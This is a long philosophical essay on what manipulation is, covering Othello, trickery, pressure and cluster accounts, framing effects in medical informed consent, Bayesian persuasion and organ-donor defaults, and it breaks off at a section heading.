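Iago's remark about Desdemona's father was true, but it did as much damage as a lie. Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* describes a more everyday example.

David and his friend Jack are both interested in Susan. Jack is a committed Catholic who prefers to date Catholics. Susan is Catholic too, but David doesn't want Jack to find out. David recently saw her going into a synagogue, and he knows she was there to meet the rabbi about a fundraiser for a non-denominational charity. At lunch he mentions to Jack that he saw her at the synagogue, hoping Jack will conclude that she is Jewish and give up on her.

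If this works, Jack has made a sensible inference, since most people who go to a synagogue are Jewish and he has no reason to suspect an exception. David said nothing false and could repeat his exact words in front of Susan. But he chose those words because he expected them to produce a false belief, and he left out the one fact that would have prevented it.

Unlike the shopper with the cereal packet, Jack hears this from a friend. Gorin draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described what people expect in a conversation, such as that the other person will say what is relevant and won't leave out what is needed. David's remark misleads Jack because Jack assumes that David is meeting these expectations. Gorin proposes adding a norm of transparency, which forbids hiding one's intentions when they bear on the other person's interests. David breaks this norm, since Jack would hear the remark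 very differently if he knew why David was making it.

One can even do this without speaking. Gorin borrows a case from Carol Rovane in which a man wants his housemate to take her umbrella and knows that she always does when the others take theirs, so he removes the other umbrellas from the stand. She sees the gap, infers that everyone else expects rain, and takes hers. The handkerchief in Cassio's room works the same way, since Cassio really does have it and Othello draws the conclusion himself.

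Noggle can explain all of this, because Jack ends up with a false belief and David wanted him to. But it does refute the view that manipulation requires false statements. Cohen goes further, with a case in which the target ends up believing nothing false. Someone reports a blunder to a colleague who is bound to suspect a certain person and lose his temper. The speaker waits a few sentences before mentioning that somebody else was responsible. By the end the colleague knows what happened, but he is still angry with the wrong person. A trickery theorist can explain this too, since the anger is misplaced.

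The account applies less easily to flattery that happens to be sincere. In another of Gorin's cases, Carlos tells his boss Lucinda that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He believes it, and she already thinks so. But he would have said it even if he didn't believe it, because he has had a bad performance review and wants her to like him. Lucinda's opinion of the reorganisation is no less accurate than before, and she is wrong only about why Carlos is praising her.

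### Failing to track reasons

Iago gives good advice when it suits him, without caring whether it is good. After Cassio loses his post over a fight, Iago tells him to ask Desdemona to speak to Othello for him. Alone on stage afterwards, Iago says that the advice is honest and is the way to win Othello back. It would be if Iago weren't planning to use her pleading as evidence that she and Cassio are having an affair.

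Gorin thinks this indifference is the essence of manipulation. He imagines a man who plans to tell a friend a huge lie in two months and needs her to trust him by then. Until then, he gives her sensible advice, makes sound arguments and says only true things that she can easily check. If she later finds the plan in his diary, she can reasonably say that he was manipulating her all along, even though everything he had persuaded her of was true.

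A defender of Noggle can answer that the friend had one faulty attitude, her trust in the man giving the advice. Radim Belohrad, who thinks that manipulators always hide their real intentions, defends Noggle against Gorin in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*. Michael Klenk objects in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that this sort of defence is nearly circular. His example is a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it. Her voters have been led to a true conclusion by good arguments. If their only failing is that they acted on an insincere influence, then manipulating people just means getting them to break a rule against being manipulated.

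Gorin explains his own view by comparing two speakers. An honest persuader who notices halfway through that his argument is unsound will usually stop, even if his listener agrees with it, because he wants her to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator in the same position carries on, because he cares only about the argument's effect. In Gorin's phrase, the manipulator's influence does not track reasons, so it leads people to sensible decisions only by luck.

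Gorin later turned this into a definition with four alternatives. On this definition, Irving manipulates Tonya into taking the local job if he deliberately influences her to take it, without coercion, and one of the following is true:

- He believes that she lacks sufficient reason to take it.
- He believes that she has sufficient reason, but that is not what motivates him.
- Her having sufficient reason does motivate him, but he deliberately leads her to take the job for some other reason.
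- He uses a means of influence that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music.

Cohen replies that the last alternative covers a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder. He also describes David, who hopes to see more of a friend of Dina's, and the friend may come to a certain party if Dina does. Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her about people there who could help her career. This seems fine, whatever else he is hoping for. In a second version, Dina is attracted to David, he knows it, and he approaches her with the same advice. Here he seems to be manipulating her. His motive and advice are the same in both versions, and nothing in Gorin's definition suggests that it matters who started the conversation.

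Two other definitions focus on damage to the target's thinking. Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation consists in intentionally using non-rational means that make someone's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo (2025) says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo stresses that the manipulator exploits her ability to act on reasons rather than bypassing it. This describes Othello well, since he insists on evidence before he will condemn his wife, and Iago therefore needs the handkerchief.

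The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all these philosophers have to say which reasons they mean, and their choice changes the verdict on Iago. If a person's reasons depend on what she believes, Othello has a reason to think Desdemona unfaithful once he believes that Cassio got the handkerchief from her. He responds to that reason, so his thinking has not obviously failed. If reasons depend on the facts instead, Othello has no reason to doubt her, and Iago has led him badly astray.

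The facts seem the better choice for Othello, but they don't settle every case. The president in Barnhill's example has a selfish reason to invade and a moral reason not to. His adviser helped him respond to the selfish reason and distracted him from the moral one. Whether this interferes with his response to "his reasons" depends on whether both kinds of reason count, and how much each does. Answering this requires a general account of what people have reason to do, which philosophers have long disputed.

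### Pressure that everyone can see

Cassio loses his post because Iago gets him drunk. Cassio says he has a weak head for drink and has already had a cup that evening. Iago tells him it is a night for celebrating and the other men are waiting. Cassio gives in, saying "I'll do't; but it dislikes me." Iago hides what he hopes will happen next, but not that he wants Cassio to drink. He is also open with Emilia about wanting the handkerchief. She says that he has asked her a hundred times to steal it, and that she is giving it to him to please him.

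Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a medical version in their book on informed consent. A doctor wants his patient to take a drug and lets the patient see that he will be upset if the patient doesn't. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. The patient has no false beliefs about what is going on, since the doctor really would be upset.

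This involves no obvious trick, and neither does ordinary nagging or sulking. Guilt trips are a mixed case. A trickery theorist can say that the target feels more guilt than she should, as the daughter with the ticket to Brazil does. But someone who goes along with a guilt trip just to end an unpleasant weekend may not feel guilty at all.

The pressure account holds that manipulation exerts more pressure than rational persuasion, which exerts none, but less than coercion. Most of its supporters claim only that such pressure is sufficient for manipulation, and accept that some manipulation works differently. It would be hard for them to claim that all manipulation involves pressure, because Iago's hints manipulate Othello without pressuring him to believe them.

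Even where there is pressure, its strength doesn't separate manipulation from coercion very well. Cohen imagines a gang member in an alley who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes to toy with people and offers you a million dollars for the shoes. Most people would find the money harder to resist than the threat of a beating. Yet the gang member is coercing you, while the rich man is at most manipulating you. Cohen also points out that "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" can be a frank warning, manipulative pressure or a coercive threat, depending on the couple.

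Joel Rudinow had already combined trickery and pressure in 1978, in one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation. He began by saying that people manipulate by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it is aimed at a weakness that the manipulator thinks will make the target unable to resist, so his final definition includes only deception and playing on a supposed weakness. In his main example, a wife tries to seduce her husband as he is leaving for his weekly poker game. He accuses her of doing it to keep him at home, and she cheerfully admits it. She has not deceived him, but she is relying on a desire that she expects to be stronger than his plans.

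Rudinow's definition covers both Othello and Cassio, but he can't explain why people use one word for what Iago does to each of them. Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation combines elements of deception and coercion, and many manipulators do use both. A teenager might pressure a friend to smoke by exaggerating how badly everyone will think of him if he refuses. But if the others really would despise him, the peer pressure involves no deception, and David puts no pressure on Jack.

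### Looking for what trickery and pressure share

Noggle tried to solve this problem in a 2025 book with what he calls the Mistake Account, which holds that pressure, like trickery, works by getting people to make a mistake. Suppose a manipulator attaches a penalty to a woman's refusing him. If the penalty is so bad that giving in is her best choice, she chooses sensibly by giving in, and Noggle doesn't count this as manipulative pressure. If the penalty is milder, she would do better to put up with it and refuse. The manipulator can then succeed only if she gives in against her own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will.

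Cassio fits this description because he knows he shouldn't drink and says why, but drinks anyway to avoid the embarrassment of refusing. Parents who buy the phone after the fortieth request also let a small, immediate discomfort outweigh what they think is best. If Noggle is right, Othello's mistake is in his beliefs and emotions, while Cassio's is in his choice.

The case of the doctor's patient is more difficult. If he will depend on this doctor for years, it may be reasonable for him to take a drug he has doubts about to keep the relationship good, and then he has made no mistake. Noggle can reply that the doctor's expectation is what matters. A doctor who expects his patient to give in because refusing would be briefly awkward is trying to exploit a weakness, even if this patient turns out to have better reasons.

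That reply doesn't work for a case Cohen takes from Barnhill. A couple are discussing whether to go camping, and one of them doesn't want to. The other calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. The partner was counting on this sensible judgment, but the move was still manipulative. Barnhill sets the case aside as manipulation of a situation rather than of a person, and says she has no single account of both. Noggle could do the same, but the Mistake Account would then unify much less than it was supposed to. Cohen thinks the distinction can't be maintained anyway, since the two kinds blend into each other.

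In another of Cohen's examples, a beggar follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop and asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives, in keeping with his own values and without any lapse of judgment. Cohen calls this manipulation. Noggle can answer this example more easily, because one could just as well say that the beggar is good at choosing his moment.

Marcia Baron looked for the common element in the manipulator's character. In a 2003 paper she treated manipulativeness as one of Aristotle's vices of excess. The manipulative person is too ready to influence others, or does it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. Someone with the opposite vice interferes too little, and might let a drunken friend drive home. On this view, trickery and pressure both show the same fault. But a bully who threatens people is also too ready to influence them, and so is the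 man who keeps giving Tonya good arguments after she has asked him to stop. Baron's account identifies something manipulators have in common, but it doesn't distinguish them from the bully or from this man.

Klenk more precisely defines manipulation as negligent influence, meaning that manipulators don't choose their methods for their power to reveal reasons to the other person. Iago is negligent in this sense, even though he planned everything carefully. So is the man in one of Klenk's examples who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has cooked. He wants her to eat it and doesn't mind whether she sees any merit in doing so. He isn't trying to give her a false belief or a misplaced emotion, and he may not want her to make any mistake.

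Because Klenk's manipulator only has to neglect something, his definition can also cover manipulation that nobody intended. Noggle's definition rules this out, and the difference matters for machines, which may have no intentions at all. But the colleague's friendly pat on the shoulder and the candidate's good suit weren't chosen to reveal reasons either. Unless Klenk can say when people owe each other that kind of care, his definition will still include many of the ordinary cases that made the simplest definition implausible.

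### Cohen's cluster concept

Cohen concludes from failures like these that there is no definition of manipulation to find. Felicia Ackerman suggested something similar in 1995. In the third chapter of *Manipulation* (2025), Cohen calls manipulation a cluster concept. He lists ten criteria, none of which is necessary, and the more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case. The first two are the kind of intention behind the influence and how strong it is. Four more are whether the manipulator gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts rational control, or hides what he is doing. The rest are how the influence affects the target, whether the influencer is acting for his own sake, whether he makes the target a pawn in a larger plan, and how little influence one would normally expect in the situation.

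Iago's treatment of Othello meets nearly all of these. Grumpy Smith's lie to the stranger meets very few. A teenager nagging for a phone is somewhere in the middle, because she is acting for herself and wearing her parents down, but openly and in a way that parents expect. Cohen thinks that people see these combinations as manipulative much as they recognise a family resemblance, without applying a rule. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), he adds that argument and other kinds of influence are often too interwoven to define manipulation by contrasting the two.

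He also argues that the rival definitions implicitly depend on this kind of perception, because one must already sense which of the two conversations about the party is manipulative to tell them apart. This objection is weaker than he suggests, since people need judgment to apply almost any definition. To decide whether someone lied, for example, they have to work out what the speaker believed. His better argument is that ordinary cases like the camping trip keep providing counterexamples to the best definitions.

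Noggle and Cohen have taken up the dispute in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. In their editorial *Manipulation*, Gabriel De Marco and Ben Davies announced an issue for September 2026 in which each man presents his view and responds to the other's. Noggle's paper sets out what he calls the four main elements of the Mistake Account, according to the journal's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026). Cohen's main paper, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), is about whether manipulation is bad, and he discusses Noggle's definition in his reply. De Marco and Davies planned a second issue for March 2027, with comments by four other philosophers.

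Desdemona is a good test of the disagreement. She promises Cassio that she will give Othello no rest until he takes him back, and will "talk him out of patience". She then asks Othello to see Cassio that night, the next day or the day after, until Othello says that Cassio can come whenever he likes and that he will refuse her nothing. On the Mistake Account, it matters whether she was counting on Othello to give in against his better judgment. Her talk of exhausting his patience suggests that she was, though he may have agreed simply because he loves her. Cohen doesn't have to settle that question, because he can say that wearing someone down is a little manipulative, and much less so when a wife does it openly for a friend's sake. But he can't tell anyone who disagrees exactly how much nagging would be too much.

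## The surgeon's choice of words: informed consent and the framing of true facts

David misled Jack by mentioning one true fact about Susan and leaving out another, but a surgeon can influence a patient without leaving anything out. She can say that 90 percent of people survive an operation or that 10 percent die, and the patient can work out either figure from the other. Yet people seem more in favor of an operation when they hear the survival rate. Psychologists call it a framing effect when describing the same facts in different words changes people's choices.

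### The lung cancer experiment

The best-known evidence is in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), by Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky. They asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many of 100 people would have died by each point in time, and others read how many would still be alive.

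| | Surgery: dead / alive | Radiation: dead / alive |
|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 10 / 90 | 0 / 100 |
| One year | 32 / 68 | 23 / 77 |
| Five years | 66 / 34 | 78 / 22 |

Surgery kills some patients at once, but after five years more of the surgery patients are alive. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that, overall, 75 percent of participants chose surgery when they read about survivors and 58 percent when they read about deaths. The doctors shifted in the same direction as everyone else. McNeil and her colleagues thought the deaths during treatment explained the result, because the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than that between 100 and 90 survivors.

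Laura Macchi and Edoardo Zulato suspected instead that people misread the mortality figures. In the mortality version, 10 of 100 surgery patients die during treatment, 32 have died by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth. Each number includes the one before, but a reader who takes each as a count of new deaths will add them up and get 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, so radiation looks better. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with the survival version, since people alive after five years were obviously alive after one.

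The first experiment repeated the original with 150 students in Milan, and the effect was much larger. With the survival wording, 81 percent chose surgery, compared with 20 percent with the mortality wording. Students of medicine and statistics were no more resistant than the rest. In a second experiment, with 180 students, half read a clearer text in which 22 "more" patients die by one year and 34 "more" by five years. Of those who read the old text, 64 percent chose surgery in the survival version and 22 percent in the mortality version. With the new text, the figures were 73 and 71 percent, so the effect almost disappeared.

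In a third experiment everyone read about deaths, and just over half of those given the original wording said the numbers were wrong. Of the 117 people in that group who chose radiation, 53 said they wanted the better long-term result, even though surgery was the option that offered it.

Much of the most famous framing effect in medicine may therefore come from an arithmetic mistake. But misreading can't explain every framing effect. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) told 364 people about a new treatment for a rare disease. Some read that 85 percent of patients survive at least five years, and others that 15 percent die within five years. Neither version required any arithmetic, yet people who read about survival rated the treatment about 2.4 points more effective on a ten-point scale.

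A higher rating doesn't necessarily lead to a different decision. In a 1998 review, Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth found that people quite reliably judge things, including medical treatments, more favourably when they are described positively. But in a 2011 Cochrane review, Elie Akl and colleagues concluded that positive or negative wording may have little consistent effect on people's health behaviour. Nearly all of the experiments above used imaginary illnesses, so they can't show how often a surgeon's wording changes a real patient's decision.

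Doctors do steer people. Kusterbeck describes a study in which Aliza Olive and colleagues read transcripts of 70 meetings between doctors and families in paediatric intensive care and found nudges in 63 of them. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers a choice without removing any option or greatly changing its cost. Favouring one frame is only one kind of nudge, so the study doesn't show how common framing is.

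### What informed consent requires

In their 1986 book with Nancy King, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of "informed consent". In the first sense, a patient gives informed consent by satisfying the rules of a hospital or legal system, usually by signing a form after a doctor has told her certain things. In the second, she gives it only if she autonomously authorises the treatment, which requires that she intends to authorise it, substantially understands what she is authorising, and is substantially free from control by others. Intention is all or nothing, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees.

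A patient who signs a form she hasn't understood may have given consent in the first sense but not the second. A patient who chooses radiation because she overestimates how many people die from surgery has also misunderstood, even though every number the doctor gave her was correct.

It is less clear whether framing controls the patient. Faden, Beauchamp and King count nearly all influence between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, but hold that some of it leaves a person autonomous. They ask how easily she could resist the influence and how much it interferes with her understanding. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that the question about resistance doesn't suit hidden influences. A patient who doesn't notice a frame has no chance to resist it, however weak it is. The question works well for open influences, such as when a doctor lets a patient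 see that he will be upset if she refuses.

Blumenthal-Barby also thinks that requiring substantial understanding excludes too much. She borrows an example from James Stacey Taylor about the English explorer Martin Frobisher, who made voyages to collect fool's gold that he believed was real. He was wrong about something very important, yet surely he was governing himself. The example is convincing about autonomy in general but less so about consent. Frobisher needed nobody's permission to collect the rock, whereas a patient who agrees to an operation is permitting someone else to do something to her. If she has badly misunderstood what the operation is, she has not permitted it.

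### How much doctors have to disclose

For much of the twentieth century, American and British courts largely let the medical profession decide what patients should hear. A doctor had to disclose what responsible doctors customarily disclosed. An American case and a Scottish one did much to change this.

In 1959 the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on the back of a 19-year-old, Jerry Canterbury, without telling him that the operation carried a risk of paralysis, which Spence put at about 1 percent. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day, and hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence said that mentioning such a small risk might frighten patients away from surgery they needed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that doctors must disclose material risks, even if medical custom does not require it. A risk is material if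 a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant in deciding about the treatment. Many American states have adopted this rule, though others still use the professional standard, which is based on medical custom.

The Scottish case was about a birth in 1999. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this because she thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small, and that most women would ask for a caesarean if she raised it, which she believed was not in their interest. Montgomery's son got stuck, was short of oxygen and has cerebral palsy.

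In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted a standard much like the one in *Canterbury* and added to it. Doctors must also disclose a risk if they know, or ought to know, that this particular patient would consider it significant. A slight risk of numb fingertips might not matter to most people but would matter a great deal to a violinist. Doctors must also tell the patient about reasonable alternatives, though in 2023 the same court held that which alternatives are reasonable is a matter of professional judgment.

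In both cases the doctor had not mentioned a risk, so neither court had to decide how to judge a surgeon who discloses a risk in the most reassuring words available.

### Is it manipulation to favour one frame?

A surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, but she can still choose her words for their effect. Suppose she says "90 percent survive" because she wants her patient to agree to the operation. On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, this looks like manipulation, because the patient probably doesn't realise that "10 percent die" would have worried her more.

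The trickery account is harder to apply. The patient has no false belief about the odds, so if his state of mind is faulty, it must be because he is too calm. But it is hard to say exactly how frightened a person should be of a one-in-ten chance of dying. Noggle's version avoids this problem by using the surgeon's own standard. If she says "survive" because she thinks "die" makes patients panic, and she wants this patient to be as worried as the risk deserves, she is counselling him. The same sentence is manipulation if she chooses it because she expects it to make him complacent.

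Blumenthal-Barby thinks it is a mistake to rely on the category for a moral verdict. She drops the word "manipulation", which already sounds like a condemnation, and calls such methods "nonargumentative influence". Some of them bypass a person's reasoning, as framing does, and others work against it, as social pressure does. Neither kind is always wrong. To judge a particular case, she asks three questions about the patient's autonomy:

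- Does the influence block any options or make them much harder to choose?
- Does the patient know that someone is deliberately influencing her, and how?
- What does she think about being influenced in this way, or what would she think if she knew?

She then asks what the patient can reasonably expect from the doctor, what the doctor owes the patient, and whether the influence would damage their relationship by implying a lack of respect. Shoppers expect a shopkeeper to put the expensive goods where they will see them. But a woman at high risk of breast cancer doesn't expect her doctor to make her more likely to take a preventive drug by describing her risk only in comparison with other women's.

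In this case, the surgeon blocks no option, and the patient is probably unaware of the framing. Whether she would endorse it may depend on how someone describes it to her. She might object if told that the surgeon mentioned survival to make her more likely to consent, but might not mind if told that the surgeon wanted to avoid frightening her and thought the operation fitted her values. Blumenthal-Barby notices this difficulty and suggests asking whether the patient is satisfied with the process on the whole. But then the test of whether a frame respects someone's autonomy is itself open to framing. It would be fairer to give her both descriptions, since both may be true.

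Asking about the relationship gives a clearer answer. Patients expect surgeons to be straightforward with them, so Blumenthal-Barby would expect a surgeon who starts with the survival rate to add how many people die. She is more relaxed about how her doctor discusses her yearly failure to exercise. She would expect the doctor to mention the people who die from inactivity without adding that millions don't.

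The philosopher Sarah Buss is less worried about autonomy, arguing that people govern themselves even though they are ignorant of many things and constantly influenced in non-rational ways. They often welcome such influence, she says, as when a lover seduces them. Blumenthal-Barby replies with two patients who don't know the risks of an operation, one because it is new and nobody has the figures yet, the other because her doctor has hidden them to get her to agree. They are equally ignorant, but only the second is having someone else's will imposed on her. Blumenthal-Barby adds that she may be happy for her husband to charm her into taking out the garbage without wanting her doctor to charm her into taking a medicine.

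She asks whether the patient would see the framing as a breach of trust if they found out. This is a better way to judge damage to the relationship than asking whether the patient does find out. She says the damage depends partly on that too, but taken alone it would favour surgeons who hide their reasons well.

### When the choice of words is evidence

The psychologists Craig McKenzie, Jonathan Nelson and Shlomi Sher argue that the two sentences often tell the patient different things, even though they seem equivalent. In 2003 McKenzie and Nelson found that people were more likely to call a cup filled to the halfway mark "half empty" if it had started out full. Listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to infer that the cup had been full. The speaker's words had given them accurate information beyond their literal meaning.

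A listener can sometimes learn something relevant to her decision from which of two logically equivalent frames a speaker picks. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie 2006) introduced a stricter standard than logical equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. Reacting differently to two frames is clearly irrational only if they are equivalent in this sense.

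Leong, McKenzie, Sher and their colleagues tested whether such inferences could produce a framing effect by themselves. Some students read that a basketball player had made 40 percent of his shots, and others that he had missed 60 percent. The "made" group estimated that a typical player makes about 42 percent of his shots, and the "missed" group about 49 percent. The researchers then gave each estimate to another student, who read both descriptions of the player. Students given an estimate from the "made" group rated him 5.5 out of 10 on average, and those given one from the "missed" group rated him 4.5. They had all read the same two descriptions, so the difference came from the estimates.

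A second experiment tested whether people who already know what is normal learn less from a frame, and the frame did seem to matter less to them. In a basketball example, the predicted difference between the two frames fell from 2.3 points for people who knew least about the sport to 0.6 for those who knew most. Their knowledge of basketball made no difference to how they reacted to the medical treatment.

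Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which implies that boys are the standard. People who were better at picking up such implications were more likely to be swayed by them, which suggests that some framing effects come from understanding language well. But participants who recognised that the sentences had influenced them were swayed less when a familiar stereotype was involved, so people can also reject what a frame implies.

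A frame can also work as an implicit recommendation. A surgeon who thinks an operation is a good idea will probably talk about survival, so a patient who takes this as a sign of her opinion is reasoning sensibly, and the framing has not bypassed his reason. But this does not excuse every surgeon. Suppose 98 percent of patients survive the operation at other hospitals, and a surgeon says "90 percent survive" to make her own results sound good. The patient infers that the odds are better than usual, when they are worse. As David did with Jack, she has used a sensible inference to produce a false belief.

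Information leakage doesn't fully explain why the framing also influenced the doctors in McNeil's experiment, who might have been expected to know what results are normal. Leong and colleagues answer that the imaginary cases gave doctors too little context to use their knowledge. That is plausible, but showing it would require an experiment with realistic cases.

### Giving both figures

The obvious remedy is to say "90 percent survive and 10 percent die". This takes the surgeon a few seconds and makes it harder for her to exploit either word. But it is not perfectly neutral because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one figure still has to come first. Canadian researchers compared people who read about survival, about death or about both when choosing between drug treatments. The participants' choices seemed to depend mainly on whether the word "survive" appeared, which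 suggests that adding the death rate may not fully cancel the appeal of the survival rate.

Giving both figures also doesn't help much if the patient doesn't understand them. Macchi and Zulato's clearer text helped more because it kept people from counting deaths twice. Information leakage suggests another improvement. A patient who hears only one figure may be trying to work out whether the odds are normal and what the surgeon would do. The surgeon can tell him both directly, and he can then ask for her reasons.

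### Steering someone who reasons perfectly

Someone who decides what information to produce can steer even a patient who ignores wording. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove this with an imaginary prosecutor and judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers the two possible mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but he must report the full result honestly.

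If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. But he can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation.

Suppose his investigation flags every guilty defendant and also a fraction *q* of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 guilty people and 70*q* innocent people. The probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is 30 / (30 + 70*q*). The judge convicts if this is at least one half, so 70*q* can be at most 30 and *q* at most 3/7. The prosecutor sets it at exactly 3/7. His investigation then flags 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60. (She is indifferent at exactly one half, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts.) She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent.

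The judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so on average at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty. Since only 30 people are guilty, no investigation could get him more than 60 convictions. Honest evidence can raise or lower a rational person's belief, but the beliefs she might end up with must average out to the one she started with. Here the judge is 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 cases and 0 percent sure in 40, which averages out to 30 percent.

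The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's evidence. Without it, she acquits all 100 defendants and is right about the 70 who are innocent. With it, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones, so she is again right about 70, but her 30 errors are now wrongful convictions instead of wrongful acquittals.

The judge also knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, but knowing it doesn't help her. She would be right no more often if she refused to convict flagged defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the sender in their model as intending to manipulate the receiver's action, but most philosophical accounts of manipulation don't fit the judge's case. On the trickery account, she is not manipulated, because nothing is hidden from her and she has no false belief or misplaced emotion. Gorin and Klenk could disagree, because the prosecutor chose the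 investigation for the convictions it would produce rather than for how well it would reveal the truth.

It seems more accurate to say that he used her than that he tampered with her reasoning. Her main complaint is that he could have run a better investigation and chose not to. The 30 innocent people she convicts have a much stronger complaint, whether or not anyone manipulated her.

A surgeon could do something similar with a test. Suppose an operation would help 30 percent of her patients, and patients agree to it if it has at least a 50 percent chance of helping them. She chooses a test that flags everyone the operation would help and 3/7 of the rest, so 60 percent of her patients have surgery and half of those don't need it. If they think the test is more accurate than it is, she has deceived them. If they know how accurate it is, they are in the judge's position, except that they came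 to the surgeon for help. If she has a better test, she owes it to them, and honestly reporting the result of a poor one is not enough.

### Too much information, or none

More information doesn't always help a patient decide. Someone who receives 40 pages of possible complications may miss the two that matter to her. In *Montgomery* the UK Supreme Court said that a doctor does not meet the duty to inform by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely getting her to sign a form. The doctor has to find out what she cares about, which takes a conversation. This demands more of the doctor than listing risks, but it also gives the doctor more discretion over what to emphasise.

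Other patients would rather not know. The court accepted that a person may decline to hear about risks, just as she may ignore the leaflet in a packet of medicine. A 1997 Council of Europe convention on biomedicine entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but requires others to respect their wish not to know it. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued in 2001 that autonomy can't support a right to ignorance, because someone who lacks crucial information is less able to govern herself. Roberto Andorno defended the right in 2004, arguing that deciding not to know is itself an exercise of autonomy.

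They are partly talking about different decisions. A patient who says "Do what you think best, and don't tell me the odds" can make that choice autonomously if she knows that there are serious risks and that she can ask about them later. But she has not weighed the operation's risks herself, so it is more natural to say that she has given up her chance to make an informed choice than that she has made one.

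Genetic tests make the right not to know harder to respect because relatives share genes. Suppose a woman's paternal grandfather had Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. She wants to be tested, but her father doesn't want to know whether he carries the gene. If she inherited it from that side of the family, he must have it too. She can keep the result to herself, but he may guess it from her face or her decision not to have children, so she can't exercise her right to know without putting his right not to know at risk.

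Withholding information from a patient who has not asked not to be told is harder to justify. Both *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* allow it when disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health, an exception lawyers call therapeutic privilege. Neither allows a doctor to keep quiet just because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor thinks she needs. Without that limit, the exception would cover what Dr. Spence and Montgomery's obstetrician did.

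Blumenthal-Barby describes a more difficult case. A competent patient hesitates to take a psychiatric drug, and his doctor knows that without it he will lose the ability to make important medical decisions. The doctor mentions the risks, but sandwiches them between the benefits so that they make less of an impression. The patient would probably object if he knew about this. Blumenthal-Barby thinks it infringes his autonomy now but might be justified because it protects his autonomy later. The doctor hasn't withheld anything, so the doctor doesn't need therapeutic privilege. But the doctor has still tried to prevent a refusal, and the courts would not allow a doctor to keep silent for that purpose.

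## Organ-donor defaults and the dispute over nudges

A government can influence whether people become organ donors without telling them anything, because it sets the default, which is what happens to a person who does nothing. Under an opt-in rule, someone becomes a donor after death only if she agreed to it while she was alive. Under an opt-out rule, which lawmakers also call presumed or deemed consent, every adult is a potential donor unless she has registered an objection. Setting a default to steer people is among the best-known nudges.

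### What defaults do to donor registers

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein of Columbia University asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and another that residents were donors unless they declined. A third group had to choose with no default. In the opt-in group 42 percent agreed to donate, compared with 82 percent in the opt-out group and 79 percent in the group with no default. Changing one's status took a single click, so the trouble of filling in forms can't explain much of the gap.

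A commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, *In the Literature* (2005), called this troubling because it suggests that how people are asked matters more than what they prefer. But about four in five people in the third group, who had to answer, said yes. Perhaps most people are willing to donate, and an opt-in rule records many of them as unwilling.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared eleven European countries. In the four with opt-in rules, between 4 and 28 percent of people had agreed to donate. In the seven with opt-out rules, between 86 percent (Sweden) and 99.98 percent (Austria) counted as consenting. The Austrian figure includes everyone who had not objected, even people who had never heard of the rule. It shows how rarely people change a default, but it is weak evidence of how many want to donate. The figures therefore don't show that Austrians are eight times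 as generous as Germans (12 percent), though people often quote them that way.

### Whether opt-out laws produce more donors

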